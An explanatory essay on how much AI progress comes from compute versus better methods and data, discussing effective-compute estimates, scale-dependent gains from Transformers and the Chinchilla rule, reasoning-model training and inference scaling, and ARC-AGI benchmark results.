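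Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better training data accounts for most of the measured gain, and that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains that compute doesn't explain. He compared Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 probably retains more obscure web material, such as old forum posts and spam, but benchmarks don't cover it. Part of Qwen3's advantage would then come from training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure.

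Epoch AI's survey finds this plausible because the known changes in design look too small for the measured gain. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' estimates for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule gives a factor of roughly 14 to 29, which leaves a factor of about 750 to 1,500 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Better data could account for some of the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute much of the 22,000-fold figure to a few methods whose advantage grows with compute. Against Millidge, the survey mentions that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

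Patel and Han (2026) studied this question experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, so a 2019 recipe could be paired with 2025 data or the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

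At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data gave the same gain as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of improvements in models gave the same gain as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The oldest dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens. The newest drew on far more of the internet, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

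The compute savings from the two kinds of improvement overlap considerably, so the two-thirds share is only a rough guide. If the savings were fully independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured saving from changing both at once was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han nevertheless report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

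The experiment is also very small. GPT-3 took about 31,000 times as much compute as the largest run. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because small models have less room for useless text. Many model improvements mainly keep very large training runs stable, so they help little at this scale. Both effects would exaggerate the importance of data. However, the study also leaves out synthetic data and new text by human experts, which could make data more important.

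With compute growing fourfold a year, the 1.57-fold saving from methods and data together accounts for about 25% of the gain. If data is left out, the model improvements, at 1.24-fold a year, account for about 13%.

The other 12 points don't necessarily support the compute-paced view. A researcher doesn't need a larger machine to think of a new way to filter web pages. Paying experts to write text requires money. Generating synthetic text takes compute, though researchers usually don't count it as part of the training run. None of these studies measured how much each source contributed to the data improvements, so they don't show which side of the dispute those improvements support.

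### What the accounting can test

Effective-compute accounting is most relevant to the sufficiency claim, that known methods would have reached a given ability with more compute. In theory, a method that is three times as efficient gives the same result as the old method with three times the compute. But this assumes that the old method would have kept improving as compute increased. Hernandez and Brown could check that for AlexNet, because AlexNet itself had reached the target. For the largest language models, the comparison relies on extrapolating an old method's performance far beyond any run that used it.

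The accounts also give some support to the claim that AI couldn't have reached a given ability without large compute. On Ho and colleagues' figures, someone using the methods of 2023 with the compute of 2014 would have had a millionth of the effective compute of a leading developer in 2023. However, an ability that first required an enormous training run may be matched two years later by a smaller model trained with far less compute. If the smaller model learned from the larger one's outputs, that route still required the large run.

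None of these studies can test whether compute sets the rate of progress, because compute and methods are not independent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in their model that investment in compute also produces better methods. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most of the clever innovations would never have happened if computing had not become cheaper, because researchers find them through trial and error that they could not have afforded. If so, some of the gain that the studies attribute to methods came from compute.

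Better methods can also lead developers to use more compute. Ho and colleagues note that the Transformer may have given developers a good way to use more compute. If so, the new design caused part of the later growth in compute, but an account of effective compute would still attribute that growth entirely to compute.

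## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

Effective-compute accounting multiplies physical compute by a single number that represents the methods in use. This works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If that proportion grows with the size of the run, no single number can represent the method, and the shares of progress credited to compute and to methods depend on how one does the calculation.

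Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this with a series of small training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If the old method with compute *C* does as well as the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. An improvement is scale-independent if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if *f* varies with *C*.

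### A gap that widens

Suppose two methods follow these power laws:

- old method: *L* = 4*C*^(−0.10)
- new method: *L* = 4*C*^(−0.15)

Here *C* is compute in multiples of a small starting budget, and *L* is the loss above what a perfect predictor would have. The methods perform equally well on the starting budget, so the gain is 1. With 100 times that budget, the new method reduces *L* to about 2. The old method needs 1,000 times the starting budget to do the same, so the gain is 10. With 10,000 times the starting budget, the new method reduces *L* to about 1. The old method needs a million times the starting budget to match that, so the gain is 100. The gain grows even though the new method itself has not been improved.

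If a field starts with the old method at *C* = 1 and ends with the new one at *C* = 10,000, it gains six orders of magnitude of effective compute, measured by the old method. Counting the extra compute first attributes four of the six to compute and two to the change of method, a split of 67% and 33%. Counting the change of method first attributes all six to compute, because the new method has no advantage at *C* = 1. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, gives 83% and 17%, but that is a convention for dividing a gain that compute and method produced together. If the two methods' lines were parallel, the order would make no difference.

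### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested which improvements had mattered by taking a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replacing one component at a time with an older version. They retuned the learning rate for each variant and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest they could all achieve. Models at that loss are very weak, since it corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

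| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Encoding by sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Improvements of this size can't add up to anywhere near the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the team reversed four of them at once, to recreate a Transformer like that of 2017, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold instead of the expected 3.55-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the old engine,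 so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

Switching from older LSTMs to a modern Transformer with all these components gave a 7.9-fold gain at the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues then used other researchers' work to estimate the gains from three things they hadn't tested. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few parts of the network work on each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the gains come to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

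### Scaling LSTMs and Transformers

The missing factor could come from scale, because Ho and colleagues' data included models far larger than these. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family, subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for the part of the text that no model can predict, and fitted a power law to the rest.

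The exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. Six years of refinements barely changed the Transformer's slope, but the LSTM's was clearly flatter. On these figures, each tenfold increase in a modern Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, since 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4. The gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a lower loss, still within the range of the experiments.

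Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the 2023 compute budget. To separate the effect of the Transformer from that of the later Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, they calculated how a 2017-style Transformer would perform if its developer followed Kaplan's earlier advice.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of logarithmic gain |
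|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's value as 7.2 at all scales, which is close to what the experiments found in tiny models but about a fiftieth of the extrapolated value for 2023. The reconstructed gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The paper suggests that this gap could come from data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that it didn't cover.

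Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the Chinchilla correction by taking DeepMind's formula for loss as true and working out how much compute Kaplan's advice wastes. Their formula puts the gain in compute efficiency at a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 11 at the compute budget of GPT-3. Kaplan's mistake thus wasted almost no compute in runs small enough to repeat many times. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, gives this as one likely reason why nobody corrected the mistake until 2022.

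### The choice of reference

When a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured yearly rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last and otherwise identical. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2 relative to ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token. Measured progress is therefore zero in the second comparison.

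Byrnes describes how this affects historical estimates. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, when the Transformer was *N* times as efficient, and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025, when it was 10*N* times as efficient. A researcher who assumes that gains don't depend on scale would conclude that methods had improved another tenfold over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though the methods hadn't changed since 2018.

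The zero in the mixture-of-experts example is less certain than the general point. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two analyses of newer versions of the design. One estimates the gain over dense Transformers as a factor of about 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other as a factor of about 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates disagree widely, but both analyses find that the gain grows with compute. If that is right, these models would show some progress even against dense Transformers, and scale-dependent changes would account for more than 88% of the reconstructed gain.

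Developers with different budgets also get different amounts of progress from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in its slope can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They had estimated the total gain at 6,930 in an earlier abstract of the paper, about twice the current figure. The finding that two changes supplied most of the gain is more robust,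 since it held throughout these variations in the exponents.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because few researchers have studied how to scale them. Transformers received years of such study, and even so, researchers divided compute badly between model size and training data until 2022. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size might have given the LSTMs a steeper line. They tried a second layer and dropout, both of which made the LSTMs worse, but they tested these only in very small models. On the other hand, the short passages used in the experiments probably favoured the LSTMs. Each was 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of a long passage.

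Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepted the criticism in his survey for Epoch AI. He wrote that the statistical models behind such estimates, including his own, tend to assume that a method's advantage doesn't depend on scale. But he thought the extrapolation was a big stretch and wanted someone to repeat the experiments at larger scale. He also noted that AI systems had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Methods whose advantage grows with compute can't explain that improvement, but better data might.

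Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They allowed a factor of 3 for better datasets at small scale, which looks low compared with Patel and Han's 12-fold gain in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, although the periods and tests differ. Patel and Han's gain of only 3.7-fold from newer recipes, however, agrees with the MIT finding that refinements since the original Transformer brought little. When a refinement mainly keeps very large runs from breaking down, a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure its value well, because the old method may fail however much compute it gets.

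### Advances that need scale and advances that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if a government stopped the supply of better chips. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at large scale but helps little, or even does harm, at small scale.

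From published results, they estimated that using the Transformer was equivalent to having 20 to 50 times as much compute. The best earlier system for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller of the first two Transformers did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23 times. The larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of older networks that had together taken 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 52 times. They estimated a gain of 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs, and classified both these and the Transformer as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances, such as rotary encoding and a way of rescaling numbers called layer normalisation, gave gains of only about 1.7 times each.

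Sanderson and colleagues then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Those two plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

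The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and came close to having no net effect on the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage as the model grew, so on these figures they depend on scale too, and there is little evidence that they would keep helping at the scale of leading models. These trends are tentative because there were only two model sizes and the runs ended long before the models had stopped improving. Some figures also conflict. In the larger model, both kinds of attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified network, which by the paper's definition should have given them gains of at least 1.

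Sanderson and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B even though it was trained on weaker chips and for 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with Llama's 30.8 million. They take this as a sign that methods can advance when compute is scarce. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary of the study, says that DeepSeek's most important innovations were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had far less compute than Meta, but still far more than the experiments above used.

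A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention are unrepresentative because they are unusually large single advances. One would expect such advances to be easier to notice early and to keep helping over a wide range of scales. The commenter conceded that if most breakthroughs help more at higher compute, the pace of past progress in methods has depended on moving to larger runs.

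### One insight and a great deal of compute

These results are some of the best evidence for the insight-limited view. A large community worked on language models between 2012 and 2023, but in the MIT reconstruction two changes account for 88% of the gain. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10. Progress in methods therefore seems to consist of long periods of small refinements with an occasional leap, and nobody can predict from chip prices when the next leap will come.

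Scaling up the LSTM would have been a poor substitute for the Transformer. If compute grows fourfold a year, making up a factor of 352 takes a little over four years. In practice it would probably have taken longer, because an LSTM has to process the tokens of a training passage in sequence, while a Transformer can process them all in parallel and so use many more chips at once. FLOP counts don't capture this advantage. The sufficiency claim, that known methods needed only more compute, is therefore weak for the methods of 2012. It is much stronger for those of 2018, because later refinements hardly changed the slope.

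Supporters of the compute-paced view can cite how little the same insights helped in small runs. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the Chinchilla rule did not reduce it at all at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Forethought compares the actual growth of compute with a case in which every run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It estimates that methods gave a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, and would have given a 155-fold gain with fixed compute. These estimates use the first version of the MIT results, which has larger gains than the current version. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so with fixed compute, progress in methods would almost have stopped after that switch.

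The Transformer let models gain more from added compute, and when it arrived depended on someone having the idea. In the years that followed, the pace of progress with it depended mostly on compute. Compute also accounted for much of the speed that earlier studies had attributed to a steady flow of new methods.

Readers disagree about what scale dependence implies for future progress. In the comments on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the MIT paper, one reader concluded that AI systems improving their own software on a fixed stock of hardware would progress slowly, because past software gains had needed growing compute. Another argued that if two changes of slope produced 91% of progress, as then reported, nobody knows what a third would do. Forethought thinks scale dependence could support either forecast. It lowers the estimate of how fast methods improved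 at fixed compute in the past, but it also makes the past a worse guide, since methods that look useless at 10²⁷ FLOP might work well at 10³².

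## Reasoning models as a test of the two views

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. This method is a good test of the two views because it arrived at a known date and took little extra training compute. Supporters of the insight-limited view can call the method a discovery, but supporters of the compute-paced view can reply that these models do far more computation for each answer.

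### How developers train a reasoning model

The developer starts with a pre-trained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards a solution, and then gives its answer. The program marks the answer right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely.

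In a simple version, the model attempts each problem several times, say 16. If 4 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The procedure raises the probability of every token in the right attempts in proportion to 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in the wrong attempts in proportion to 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that already succeeds sometimes.

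Over many rounds, the model learns to make good use of much longer chains of thought. Developers then have two new ways to use more compute. They can run more reinforcement learning, which requires the extra compute only once, or let the finished model write more before it answers, which requires extra inference compute every time someone uses it. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens uses roughly 30 times the compute for each answer.

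### A gain of about ten times

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. They based the estimate on an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

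These estimates rest on few models and on guesses about which models were built from which. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They could not use the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, partly because its base model had learned from an earlier version of R1. A pre-training run equivalent to the largest gains might be impossible, because there isn't enough text. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the changes that can't really be expressed as an efficiency gain.

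The tenfold figure also combines better training with longer answers. Researchers can partly separate the two in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch off its extended thinking. Ho and Berg credited about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), allowed for this by comparing the two models at equal output length.

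| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Most of the gain therefore came with extra inference compute, but it also depended on the new training, without which the model could not have used a chain of thought 30 times as long to the same effect. The new training is a scale-dependent improvement, like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, except that its advantage grows with the compute spent on answering. How much credit goes to the training and how much to the compute again depends on which is counted first.

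A fairer comparison would give the older model the same inference compute, used as effectively as possible, for instance by generating many answers and choosing among them. OpenAI's chart for o1 doesn't allow this comparison. It shows scores rising steadily each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor. Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that brute-force sampling can produce the same shape. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

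### Better models from smaller training runs

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more striking evidence for the role of insight. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the gap equals about a year of progress.

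In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, the later stages of training. With the reasoning techniques, it would get equal performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the techniques and the model's size, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train the model on and the compute for experiments.

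Pre-training still worked, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as its size predicted.

Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the very largest runs grew fivefold each year. Progress nevertheless sped up. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

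This break came five months before o1 appeared, which weakens the argument that reasoning models caused it. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month on their own scale, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they ran their detection method on artificial data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later results best on three of four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of software task that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. On these measures, reasoning models showed a sudden jump and then improved two to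 three times as fast as the rest.

The jump looks like the effect of a new method, but the steeper trend after it is harder to attribute to either method or compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold within months, from o1 to its successor o3. Growth that fast was possible only because developers had started from so little. The article projected that growth would slow to about fourfold a year once reasoning training reached the size of the largest training runs, and that progress might slow as well. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Yet in September 2026 Epoch AI still described the frontier as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year since o1, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The figure for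 non-reasoning models may understate what pre-training could have achieved, because developers no longer put their best efforts into those models.

The gains are also uneven. The three measures on which progress accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, continued at its earlier rate, though only about a year of data predates reasoning models. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and little on tests of fiction writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. If extra computation alone had produced the acceleration, it would probably have been broader. The pattern suggests that developers were limited by what they could check.

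### What each further gain costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts of o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, to estimate how much more inference and reinforcement learning compute improve performance. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each covered about a hundredfold range. A hundred times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, he estimated, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

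To compare these with pre-training, Ord used two estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times the training compute. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so he got the following rough multiples.

| Where developers add compute | To go from 20% to 80% on AIME | To match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | not estimated | 100× |
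| Inference | 100× | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

Reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute partly because it may give the model a single score after thousands of tokens, while pre-training gives it feedback on every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

At first, reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little effect on total training compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and the one after that raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times the previous total. Ord concluded in October 2025 that about one more step of scaling was possible at a relatively small increase in total compute. Only inference would then be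 left to scale, which he regards as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputes both halves of the cost argument. The 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers, and the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much as GRPO, an older, common algorithm, from the same proportional increase in compute. The runs were much smaller than those for o1 and o3, so the comparison shows only that the slope can change.

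Inference costs fall quickly too. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At a tenfold yearly decline, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. These figures may overstate the decline, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

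Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different things. Ord describes the cost of advancing the frontier with today's methods, while Epoch AI's falling prices apply to abilities that the frontier has already passed, so they don't refute Ord's curves. The possibility of a steeper curve is a more serious objection, but it lends considerable support to the insight-limited view, because if Ord is right about the present algorithms, further progress at an affordable price depends on finding better ones.

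### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it exactly to a new grid. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that scores on the first set of puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's pre-training compute had meanwhile grown about 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by Ord's rule of thumb of a hundredfold for each GPT generation, but this had barely improved scores.

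Scores rose when developers changed what their systems do while answering. Some programs adjusted their parameters on the examples in each puzzle. Others used refinement loops, in which the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. OpenAI's o3 used so much inference compute that each puzzle cost about $4,500. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the puzzles for about $12 each. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this 390-fold drop in cost to running fewer attempts in parallel.

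Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, rose in the same way but faster. Leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about 14 dollars a puzzle, and by July GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at what The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called a negligible cost. A contest with strict compute limits gives some idea of what methods could do without scale. The winning entry scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while the best commercial system at the time, without those limits, scored about 54%. The winners also needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training puzzles.

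ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose goals and rules the player has to discover without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort.

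| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
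| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. Using the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, Astra beat its best Standard score and cost less. ARC Prize published no FLOP counts, and prices are an imperfect substitute. But in the cases both harnesses solved, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so extra inference compute can't explain the higher scores.

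OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The original harness had deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if developers reported them along with the cost and had not made them for the test.

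The 37-point difference between Astra's two best scores therefore comes entirely from method, but it hardly reflects a new insight, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in place and the Standard harness removes it. The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Astra's 62.7% within about five months matters more. Running costs don't show how much compute went into training Astra, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much of that rise came from compute and how much from methods.

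### Sufficiency, necessity and rate since 2024

The sufficiency claim, that known methods needed only more compute, is weaker for the methods of early 2024. Pre-training might have reached o1's level on science questions with about ten times the compute, but a far larger increase had brought little improvement on the ARC puzzles. The claim is stronger once reasoning models are included, since o3 continued o1's training curve with about ten times the reinforcement learning. Both ingredients of these models were also general methods of the kind Sutton recommended.

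Being the first to reach a new level of performance still seems to require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning can't start from a model that fails every problem, and o3's early results cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. The compute needed to repeat a result later falls quickly. Vahdati and colleagues describe a program with only 7 million parameters that solves 45% of the original ARC puzzles, although it can do nothing else.

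The period counts most clearly against the claim that the size of training runs sets the rate of progress, because leading models improved nearly twice as fast while their training compute grew slowly. But total compute still grew. Epoch AI estimates, from projections in the press, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to about 9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The new method may also have needed base models good enough to learn from their own successes, which came from earlier scaling. How far the period supports the view that compute sets the pace depends on whether that compute led researchers to the new method.

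## Whether compute also sets the pace of new ideas

In 2013 Robin Hanson suggested that better hardware lets people find better algorithms. If he was right, how fast researchers come up with new ideas depends partly on the supply of chips.

Hanson noted that computing had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other useful product had matched. Algorithms for real problems seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of that. Huge companies make hardware in large, tightly coordinated projects, while Hanson saw algorithms as the work of many small artisans who watched and copied one another. It would be odd for two such different processes to advance at similar rates without a common cause.

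His preferred explanation was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the hardware to try most of them. Each generation of machines lets them try more, and a few of these ideas beat the best existing method. He considered three other explanations. Digital technologies might all improve quickly because people can reason about them formally, but many of them don't improve quickly. Software tools might speed up both chip design and programming, but accounts of that work gave the tools little credit. Better algorithms might drive chip design, but that didn't match what he had heard.

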